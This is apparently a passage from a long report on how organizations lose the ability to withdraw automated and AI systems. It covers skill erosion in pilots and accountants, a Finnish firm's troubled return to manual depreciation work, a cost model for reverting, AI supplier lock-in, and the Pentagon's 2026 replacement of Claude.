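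The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* describes a general refusal, but METR's own account is more limited. METR thinks reluctance to work without AI affected a minority of developers and tasks, and the 57 participants agreed to do some work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main reason was that developers expected AI to save them a lot of time. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and AI only two, though he may have been able to do them himself.

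An employer can overcome this reluctance more easily than a lack of skill, because it can pay people more or instruct them to do the work. That becomes harder if they can leave for a rival that lets them use AI. Reluctance can also turn into inability, since a programmer who chooses to work only with AI for several years gets no practice working without it.

Telling people not to use AI may not be enough, either. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. These were online workers with little at stake, but if an employer withdraws one AI system, its staff could well switch to another without telling anyone, leaving the employer to believe wrongly that people were doing the work themselves again.

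### Which skills last

Casner and colleagues' study of pilots is still valuable because it tested several skills in the same people. The 16 participants flew Boeing 747-400s for American airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they practised even occasionally with all the automation off, but most could still control the aircraft by hand in the simulator. While approaching the airport area without autopilot or computed guidance, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and strayed from the assigned speed on seven, compared with four of 48 on autopilot.

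The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that manages the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, so they had to navigate with older radio equipment. All but one could tune the equipment correctly, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot has to abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, most of them by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

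The researchers also gave the 16 pilots false airspeed readings and disabled the system that would normally have warned of the fault. All of the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times before resolving the problem. Pilots who reported practising for puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures. Practice may therefore do little to restore this skill unless it includes faults that people have not seen before.

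The study has no record of how well these pilots navigated before they came to rely on automation, so it can't measure how much skill they had lost. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that skills fade when people supervise without paying attention, but with only 16 volunteers the study is a weak test of that idea.

An older experiment, published in 1971, supports the same division between skills. Casner and colleagues describe how Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to do mental calculations and recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Practice requirements for pilots allow for this difference by permitting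 a much shorter break before flying on instruments than before flying by sight.

Hand-eye skills therefore seem to last for months or years with little use if people learned them thoroughly. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for future pilots who get less training in flying by hand. People need regular practice to remember a procedure, keep track of a process and work out why something has gone wrong, however well they once learned to do so. Office work consists largely of tasks like these, so a benefits department or a software company has less reason than an airline to expect its staff to keep their old skills.

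## How organizations forget the manual process

An organization can forget how to do a job even while several of its employees can still do parts of it. To check benefit claims by hand, for example, a department needs staff who can judge whether a document is genuine, but someone also has to know which documents to ask for, who takes the doubtful cases, and what to do when two records disagree. This knowledge is part of organizational memory, which is what an organization knows through its records, routines, roles and long-serving staff.

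### Where the knowledge sits

Research on organizational memory usually starts from an article that the management scholars Walsh and Ungson published in the Academy of Management Review in 1991. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how later papers cite the article, calls it the seminal work on the subject. Walsh and Ungson place organizational memory in individuals, shared culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the organization's structure, and the physical workplace. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* also counts databases, file cabinets, and the relationships that employees use to get work done.

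Automation can empty each of these stores without anyone intending it:

- *People.* Employees lose the skills the task needs, or never acquire them.
- *Routines.* If a clerk used to compare a colleague's figures with last year's, and software now produces figures that always agree, the clerk stops comparing them.
- *Records.* The team rewrites its instructions around the software. The old manual stays on a shelf and goes out of date as the law changes.
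- *Roles.* Managers cut or merge the job whose holder was responsible for knowing the rules.
- *Physical arrangements.* A department that no longer sees claimants in person gives up its interview rooms.

These stores of knowledge can partly substitute for one another. A team can manage with just its expert or just a good manual. Automation is a particular threat because it can deplete all of the stores over the same few years.

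### How fast organizations forget

Most attempts to measure forgetting come from manufacturing. Factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Researchers have traditionally measured this experience by cumulative output, which assumes that a factory never forgets. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that what organizations learn through production depreciates rapidly, so cumulative output significantly overstates what they still know.

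Their evidence came from American shipyards in the Second World War, and it has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. His estimates of forgetting are much smaller and "may well be zero".

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) covers 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year the suppliers lost more than 16% of their quality gains from experience, and 13% of those from the initiatives. If an organization lost 16% of its knowledge every year, it would have about 30% left after seven years.

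That calculation is only an illustration. The suppliers were still making parts, so the study does not measure what happens when people stop doing a task. Forgetting also depended on the type of knowledge, as gains from improving a process faded while gains from quality assurance did not. Given this and Thompson's result, no single rate of forgetting will fit every organization.

In the same study, knowledge embedded in technology depreciated more slowly than knowledge embedded in routines or people. That is a good reason to put knowledge into a system, provided the organization keeps the system. If it withdraws the system, it loses its longest-lasting store of knowledge and has to rely on routines and people, where knowledge decayed faster.

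### An accounting firm that removed its software

A Finnish company had this experience with software that handled a single accounting task. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added interviews and a theory of the causes. The company, called AccComp in both papers to protect its identity, has nearly 1,000 employees and a unit that keeps the books for other companies.

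The task was fixed-asset accounting. Companies spread the cost of a building, machine or vehicle over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, a company can deduct a different amount in its accounts than on its tax return. Suppose it writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in this year's accounts but only €6,000 on its tax return. It deducts the other €4,000 on a later return, and an accountant has to keep track of that amount until then. Untracked differences accumulate over the years and become hard to trace. The law and the tax agency offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

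Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand because their general business software did not meet the Finnish requirements. The company then bought a specialist program, though the 2018 paper dates its use from 2005. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures for the accounts and the tax return. It also produced reports formatted like the tax agency's forms, along with answers to questions the agency was likely to ask. The program apparently followed rules that its vendor wrote and updated, so it was not AI in the current sense of a model trained on data.

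AccComp did take precautions that a manager worried about skill erosion might well have asked for. It appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. The vendor also offered courses, and the program had a function that explained its calculations.

None of these measures worked very well, because nobody had to use them. The company encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and never assessed their skills. One accountant, Amy (all names are pseudonyms), remembered tuning out in the internal sessions because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". The accountants rarely opened the explanation function. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the function may even have encouraged reliance on the software, because staff felt reassured that they could look up an explanation if they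 needed one.

The accountants also stopped checking the program's reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for their contents. When the agency asked a question, an accountant named Mary pasted in the program's answer. This caused no trouble at the time because the program's figures were right.

### Why the software went, and what failed

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to run all the company's accounting on one system, to make its software simpler and more uniform. They dropped the old general accounting system and the asset program, though they had no complaint about the asset program's results.

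The managers meant to replace other systems with a new one, but the new system had no functions specific to fixed assets. As a result, the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel, which the managers had not planned.

Before the switch, the accountants told the managers which features they wanted. The managers did not act on every request, and the accountants could not give them a complete list because they did not know everything the old program did. According to one accountant quoted in the 2018 paper, the new system's planners considered one function a "luxury feature" and left it out. That function allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation to each asset.

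The key user disliked the decision to remove the program and left the company soon afterwards, taking most of the team's remaining knowledge of the rules.

For some months nothing seemed wrong. Then clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that nobody had allocated two years of depreciation differences. AccComp had to hire consultants from the vendor whose program it had just dropped. The consultants traced the differences in Excel and produced correct tax reports, which spared the company sanctions, according to one accountant. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures now.

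The delay makes it harder to judge whether a withdrawal has succeeded. Factory staff who can't run a machine by hand find out at once, but AccComp's accountants kept producing balance sheets and tax reports that looked finished. The work therefore appeared to have returned to people even though an essential step was missing.

### How the firm recovered

The accountants relearned the task from several sources. They could still look up past figures for long-standing clients in an offline version of the old program. They copied its tax forms into Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated the numbers, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help.

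Managers organized workshops around example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses. This time attendance was compulsory. They also had the accountants write manuals so that the team would not depend on one person's memory again.

| Store | What remained after the removal | How AccComp rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Accountants with partial knowledge, and a unit head who knew the task well | Compulsory courses, workshops, self-study |
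| Routines | The allocation step was missing | The vendor's consultants traced the differences; staff worked through cases together |
| Records | Old client data and the program's manual | Accountants wrote new manuals |
| Roles | The key user had left | The whole team was to hold the knowledge, with the team leader as a last resort |
| Tools | Excel and a general accounting system | The company later tried to automate some repetitive steps |

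By mid-2017, about two years after losing the software, the team was clearly improving its skills. Neither paper measures whether the accountants regained the speed or accuracy they had in the years before the software, so AccComp only partly fits the description of a deployer whose staff cannot restore the work within a year or two. Even after the skills returned, the work took more time. Sue, who had been with the company for 15 years, had mainly done basic accounting, with some fixed-asset work. After the change, fixed assets took up most of her time.

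The accountants asked for the automatic functions back. Managers initially refused because they felt the accountants should have the knowledge themselves, but later tried to add some automation to the new system. The outcome was therefore closer to narrower automation than to a permanent return to manual work.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute AccComp's trouble to a pattern known as "shifting the burden". People relieve a difficult problem with a quick remedy, which gradually weakens their ability to deal with the problem in any other way.

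The accountants at AccComp had a tedious and complicated task. They could make it easier by getting better at it through practice, which is slow, or by relying on the program, which helped immediately. Practice meant attentively following each step of the work, keeping up with the rules, and checking the results.

Relying on the program made the accountants complacent. They assumed all was well without knowing what the program was doing. They then paid less attention in all three ways, and their skills declined. Doing the task by hand would now have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

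A second feedback loop involved management. The program saved time, which improved the unit's performance. Managers saw the improvement and no sign of harm, so they had no reason to insist on training. Without that pressure, the accountants paid even less attention to how the work was done. John, the team leader, recalled that they had not recognized the risk at the time.

Both loops resulted from the program's reliability. If it had made a mistake every month, the accountants would have had to find and correct it, and would have kept some of their skill. An organization may therefore find it hardest to take work back from its most reliable systems. This matters because even a system that works well can be withdrawn. AccComp removed its program for reasons unrelated to its performance, and governments and suppliers also had reasons unrelated to performance when they cut off Nayara and threatened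 to cut off Cursor's customers.

There is a reasonable case for letting the skill go. Staff who maintain a skill they never use have less time for other work, and John said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way forward. He also came to see some good in having to understand the task again, because staff would notice if a program made a calculation error.

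The stronger argument for keeping the skill is legal responsibility. In Finland, an accountant who files a false tax report can be imprisoned in extreme cases, and the company can face a higher tax bill. AccComp's staff remained responsible for figures they could not explain. When Carol, the head of the unit, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the program's report.

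Carol's question would have been more useful before the company removed the program, since such questions can be an easy way to detect the problem early. Staff's skill is hard to measure while a system is running, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest assessing their attention instead. A manager can ask whether staff know what the system does at each step and whether they examine its output.

### How far one firm's experience goes

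The AccComp case shows that an organization can forget how to carry out a process while the people responsible for it still work there, without them or their managers noticing. It doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers found the case by accident while interviewing accountants about automation in general. They note that companies have good reason to hide such episodes, so the lack of similar published cases is weak evidence that such episodes are rare. The researchers would also have had less reason to report on a company that switched back to manual work without difficulty.

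The evidence on skills is also limited. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the erosion themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before the program was introduced. The researchers later checked their model with professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but this does not show that it is correct.

Sue had done the task by hand and lost the ability, but Amy had never done it without the program, so "forgetting" is not quite the right word for her.

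Poor planning of the software change may have caused part of the trouble. A careful inventory of the old program's functions might have revealed the allocation step before the switch, and the key user might have stayed if managers had handled the decision differently. But this explanation overlaps with skill erosion, because the accountants, who were the obvious people to draw up the inventory, no longer knew what belonged on it.

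The researchers propose comparing companies that kept a program with companies that used the same program but dropped it. This would help separate the effect of automation from the effect of one company's mistakes.

### What an AI deployer might have left

AccComp had several advantages that an organization withdrawing an AI system may lack. It chose when to stop and kept access to the old program's records, whereas Nayara complained that Microsoft's suspension had restricted its access to its own data. AccComp could also buy help from its vendor, but a provider that has ended a contract or received a government order may be unwilling or unable to help.

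Most importantly, people could recover the program's rules. Its calculations came from tax law, and the accountants could work out some of the steps by comparing inputs with outputs. A deployer that removes a machine-learning model can keep its past decisions, but these may not reveal a procedure a person could follow. For example, DWP's staff could not learn to detect fraud from the model's scores.

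Such a deployer would have to return to the procedure people used before the model arrived, or invent a new one. The old procedure is useful only if someone recorded it and if the law, the customers and the volume of work have not changed too much since. AccComp's accountants had to study the current tax rules even though they were returning to a task that other accountants had never stopped doing by hand.

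## What going back costs, and why the cost grows

When AccComp returned to manual accounting, it had to pay for consultants and courses, and its accountants had to spend more time on the work from then on. The consultants and courses were part of the restoration cost, the one-off cost of making the work possible again without the system. This cost covers hiring, training, rebuilding procedures and any output lost in the meantime. The accountants' extra time is a running cost, which lasts as long as people do the work. Of the two, the restoration cost tends to grow the longer a system stays in use.

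### Changing supplier or returning to people

Economists have mostly studied a related problem, the cost of changing supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey written for the 2007 *Handbook of Industrial Organization*, explains that a customer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment specific to the current one. The investment can be in equipment, a working relationship, or learning to use a product.

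*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the equivalents for AI, including agent tools that a company has configured and given permissions, connections to other applications, libraries of prompts, and internal tests tuned to how one model behaves. The company also has to test any new model on its own work.

Switching hosts may require some testing even if the model stays the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host the same open-weight models. Its public data cover price and speed much better than answer quality, so they can't prove that one host is as good as another.

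Returning the work to people involves different costs:

| What has to change | Moving to another AI model | Returning to people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and integrations | Adjust or rebuild them | Replace them with instructions and screens that staff can use |
| Testing | Repeat it on the new model | Check that staff meet the old standard |
| Approval, in regulated work | Possibly certify the new system | Possibly find licensed staff |
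| Current users | Learn how the new model behaves | Learn or relearn the task |
| Staff who have left | Little effect | Recruit and train replacements |

Farrell and Klemperer separate learning costs from transactional costs, such as the cost of returning rented equipment. A customer incurs a transactional cost with every switch, but a customer who has learned to use two products can return to the first without relearning it. Staff who did the work before the system arrived should likewise be able to resume it without retraining. If they have forgotten how, the organization incurs part of the learning cost again, and if they have left, it incurs all of it.

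### When reversion pays

A simple rule shows how a rising restoration cost affects the decision to revert. Let *h* be the yearly cost of having people do the work, *a* the yearly cost of the system, and *e* the yearly cost of the system's errors beyond what people's own errors would cost. Keeping the system costs *a* + *e* a year, so reverting saves *a* + *e* − *h*.

Money saved in future is worth less than money today. At a discount rate *r*, £1 saved *t* years from now is worth £1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, and £1 saved every year forever is worth £1/*r*. The organization has to pay the restoration cost, *K*, at the start. Reversion therefore pays when

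(*a* + *e* − *h*) / *r* > *K*, which is the same as *e* > *h* − *a* + *rK*.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the work would cost £1.0m a year with people and costs £0.2m with the system, and the discount rate is 10%. If restoring the human process were free, going back would save money once the system's errors cost more than £0.8m a year. Each £1m of restoration cost raises that threshold by £0.1m a year.

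| Restoration cost | Reversion pays once yearly errors cost more than | The same, if the savings last only five years |
|---|---|---|
| £0.5m | £0.85m | £0.93m |
| £2m | £1.0m | £1.33m |
| £4m | £1.2m | £1.86m |

An error cost of £0.9m justifies reversion early on but not later. Going back would save £0.1m a year, worth £1m in total, so it pays only while restoration costs less than £1m. An organization could pass that point fairly soon. If it had to hire a whole new team and train it for a year while the system kept running, the wages alone would come to £1m. A restoration cost of £4m is four years' wages, which is a lot for recruitment and ordinary training but more plausible for work that needs long professional training.

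The last column matters because few managers would count on savings lasting forever. If they expect a much better system in five years, £1 saved each year until then is worth about £3.79 today, compared with £10 if the savings never ended. An error cost of £0.9m would then not justify reversion even at a restoration cost of £0.5m, so expecting better AI gives managers a reason to put up with a bad system for now.

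Under the rule, the organization counts only the money it would still have to spend to leave, not what it paid to adopt the system. So none of this is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a project because of what they have already spent on it.

### Why waiting can make sense

The same reasoning applies to adoption. If installing the system costs £1m, an organization that still uses people should adopt it only if its errors would cost less than £0.7m a year. An organization that already has the system, and would need £4m to restore the manual work, should go back only if errors cost more than £1.2m a year. Between those two figures, each should carry on as it is, so two organizations with the same task and costs could sensibly do the work differently because of what they chose years earlier.

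Economists call this kind of persistence hysteresis, and uncertainty makes it stronger. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms put off investing until prices are well above their long-run average cost, yet stay in business through long periods of losses. He explains this by comparing investments to financial options: a firm that acts now gives up the chance to wait and decide when it knows more.

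A deployer risks paying to bring the work back and then seeing the provider fix the errors. It can't recover that money, and it would have to spend more to readopt the system. Waiting avoids this mistake, so errors must cost more than the rule suggests before leaving is justified.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a mathematical treatment of the same problem, shows that firms tend to do nothing over a wider range of conditions as sunk costs increase, and that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are persistent. Likewise, a manager who believes a system's errors are permanent has less reason to wait.

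The argument for waiting is weaker if the restoration cost rises in the meantime. In the example, a manager facing errors of £0.9m a year might spend two years finding out whether they are permanent. If the restoration cost passes £1m in that time, the manager will find out too late to use the answer.

A deployer can lose its chance to withdraw in this way without making an obvious mistake. If errors cost £0.9m and restoration costs £4m, it pays £1.1m a year for work that people could do for £1.0m, yet it is still right to keep the system. This weakens the assumption that organizations will withdraw authority when they have good reason, because faults that would have justified withdrawal in the first year no longer do.

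### Cheaper and more interchangeable models

Falling AI prices make reversion less attractive even if the restoration cost stays the same. If the system's yearly cost drops from £0.2m to £0.1m, the error threshold rises by £0.1m in every row of the table. Prices can fall sharply. According to Taboga, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, cost $2.19.

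Competition also limits how far a provider can exploit its customers' dependence. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, a seller can charge a locked-in customer almost the full switching cost on top of what a rival would charge. Sellers therefore offer bargains to win customers, then raise prices.

Suppose the errors in the example cost only £0.3m a year. If the customer's only alternative were to go back to using people, and restoration cost £4m, the provider could raise its price from £0.2m to almost £1.1m a year before the customer had reason to leave. If the customer could instead move to an equally good rival for a one-off £0.3m, a permanent price rise of just over £0.03m a year would be reason enough to switch.

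A choice of suppliers thus protects a deployer well against a price rise or a fault in one model. It doesn't help if all the models share a fault, or if the deployer decides that a person should do the work. It could also raise the restoration cost, because an organization that can replace a failing model within weeks has little reason to keep staff who could do the work without one.

### How often organizations change supplier

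Organizations seem to change AI suppliers fairly rarely, although much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. In the previous year, 11% had switched vendors, 66% had upgraded to another model from the same provider, and 23% had not changed models. It also found that buyers tend to move to the best new model instead of saving money with an older one, so their AI bills may fall more slowly than prices do.

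In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found a similar pattern in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competing models did not obviously change. Fradkin could not tell whether customers stayed because Claude was better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, because of its brand, or because it was integrated with their coding tools.

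Many organizations add suppliers without leaving the ones they have. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, conducted for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. In the survey, 81% used or were testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Customers still used OpenAI's older models heavily, often because these "work well enough", and Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising.

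More recent figures from OpenRouter seem to contradict this, but they mainly reflect faster growth in the use of other models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though the number of tokens they processed almost tripled. At least one customer, the startup Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. OpenRouter also makes changing models unusually easy, and Fradkin warns that programming and role-playing apps account for a disproportionate share of its traffic.

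Executives may underestimate the work involved. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) describes a survey of 542 American executives, 89% of whom thought they could change AI vendor within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt failed or took significantly more effort than expected. That figure combines failures with overruns, so it does not show how many attempts failed. The survey is also marketing for Zapier, which sells software meant to make switching easier.

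IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports on executives who were less confident. In a 2026 study by IBM and Oxford Economics, 71% of the 1,000 surveyed said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since a switch can be difficult and still take less than four weeks.

Replacing the cloud service that hosts a model may be harder than replacing the model. According to CIO Dive, the European Commission has said that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs.

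These figures all concern substitution. The nearest thing to evidence on reversion is a question in Flanigan's survey about what would happen if the main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow. Only 6% of executives said they could stop without interruption, and another 20% expected to lose efficiency but keep their core functions. A further 47% expected at least one key function to stop working correctly, and 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. A sudden loss is harder to handle than a planned return to manual work, and the executives were guessing. The example's increase in restoration cost from £0.5m to £4m is therefore not based on any measurement. The research on skill erosion and organizational memory makes some growth likely but doesn't establish how much.

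### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the costs that the deployer pays. If a hiring system wrongly rejects good applicants, the rule includes the employer's loss of good staff but not the applicants' loss of jobs. Suppose a system's errors do £1.5m of harm a year and the deployer bears £0.6m of it. Under the rule, the deployer in the example should keep the system even if restoration were free. If it had to pay for all the harm, reverting would be worthwhile even if restoration cost £4m. Compensation claims and fines can narrow this gap by making the deployer pay for more of the harm.

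Legal duties can override the calculation. A court may order an organization to stop using a system however much it costs to restore the manual work. A public body may have a duty to keep providing a service, which would stop it from switching the system off until enough staff are ready.

The rule also averages the cost of a rare disaster over the years. A 5% yearly chance of a £10m loss counts the same as small mistakes that cost £0.5m every year. A small organization that could absorb the small mistakes might not survive the £10m loss, so it would have good reason to revert earlier.

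Managers may also lack the numbers they need. A random sample like DWP's can help them estimate the error cost, but not the restoration cost, which AccComp discovered only after it had dropped its program.

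## Replacing one AI supplier: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, removed Anthropic's model Claude from its systems. Most of the evidence on changing AI supplier comes from surveys in which executives guess how hard a move would be, but here a large organization went through with one. Officials and contractors talked to reporters throughout, and their accounts provide a fair amount of evidence about how long the removal took and what made it difficult.

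### What Claude did for the military

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that Anthropic said in June 2024 it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, on classified US government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, according to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That July, Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

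Many military users reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence. According to a BBC report of 5 October 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

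Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude had no connection to weapons, so officers kept the formal authority to order a strike, much as DWP's staff keep theirs to refuse an advance. But Claude's summaries affected what those officers knew when they decided.

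### The dispute and the order

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It objected to a clause in Anthropic's terms that banned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon argued that both restrictions had many gray areas and that it could not litigate individual cases with a private company.

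After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's directive, which also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notice in early March was narrower. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

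The military had six months to phase Claude out. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The Pentagon had two advantages that Nayara lacked when Microsoft suspended its services. First, Anthropic did not cut it off, so the old system could keep running while the department prepared new ones. Amodei said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during combat, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Second, OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic and announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the order. Even so, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products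 in use in Iran operations.

### Resistance from users

Hegseth could order the removal, but thousands of people had to carry it out, and some disagreed with it. A Reuters report of 19 March in Air Force Times describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows, or series of automated tasks. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. An official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

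Some of the delay arose because people thought the order might not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly because they expected a settlement before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

Some tasks went back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were in some cases querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously used Claude. This is the clearest report in this case of tasks returning to people, but it comes from one anonymous official about three weeks after the order, with no indication of how many tasks were involved, how much slower they became, or whether another model later took them over. Staff had also been using Claude for less than two years, so many would have remembered how to work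 without it.

### What had to change

Installing a different model apparently took less work than changing the software around it. Scientific American reported that the swap takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was simple. But Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose the AI agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data.

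Each replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon says the whole removal took just over seven months. Saunders may have been thinking of a bigger change, since only the model inside Maven changed. The Pentagon may also have hurried the approvals because of the order. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, or whether the reviews were as thorough as usual.

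Users also had to learn how the new models go wrong. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to a machine, early in the change, because staff would be looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. No published data show whether this happened, and a count of the systems moved to a new model would not show it either.

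### When Claude actually left

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Accounts of what happened next conflict, and most come from interested parties.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Account | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for technology | About 90% had moved, and all the Maven work had moved "months ago" | He led the failed talks with Anthropic and had called Amodei a liar |
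| 5 October | Pentagon spokesperson | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | The department had missed its own deadline |
| 5 October | The BBC's sources, including former officials and contractors | The military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran | Some may prefer Claude or earn money from work built on it |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | The Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact | Palantir runs Maven and benefits if customers think switching is easy |

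Michael's figures come from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and Sankar's claim comes from *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). The Pentagon gave MeriTalk and the BBC the same statement.

Michael and the BBC's sources may contradict each other less than they seem to. The sources said that Claude was part of Maven and that the military was still using Claude the week before, but the BBC's report does not specify that the use that week was in Maven. Claude could have been removed from Maven over the summer and kept in some of the remaining 10%. It is also unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. If it is a share of systems, a few heavily used ones could have accounted for much of the remaining use.

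The six months that began with the order ended on 27 August, so the Pentagon's announcement came 39 days late. The BBC could not find out why. Kahn, who had no obvious stake in the dispute, thought the delay showed that these models are "not just plug and play".

Sankar's claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with officials' accounts of lost productivity in March, unless he meant after the new models were running. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, because the models changed in between. That also means Michael's comparison may mostly reflect several months of general progress in AI.

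One of Vincent's anonymous officials said that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. They blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let them build agents or connect AI to their inbox. A different model with those features might have closed much of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that removing Claude caused a large loss.

Michael later cast some doubt on whether all use had ended. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer allows for other uses, which the October statement had ruled out. The safest reading is that Claude had left the military's main operational systems by early October.

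### The two court rulings

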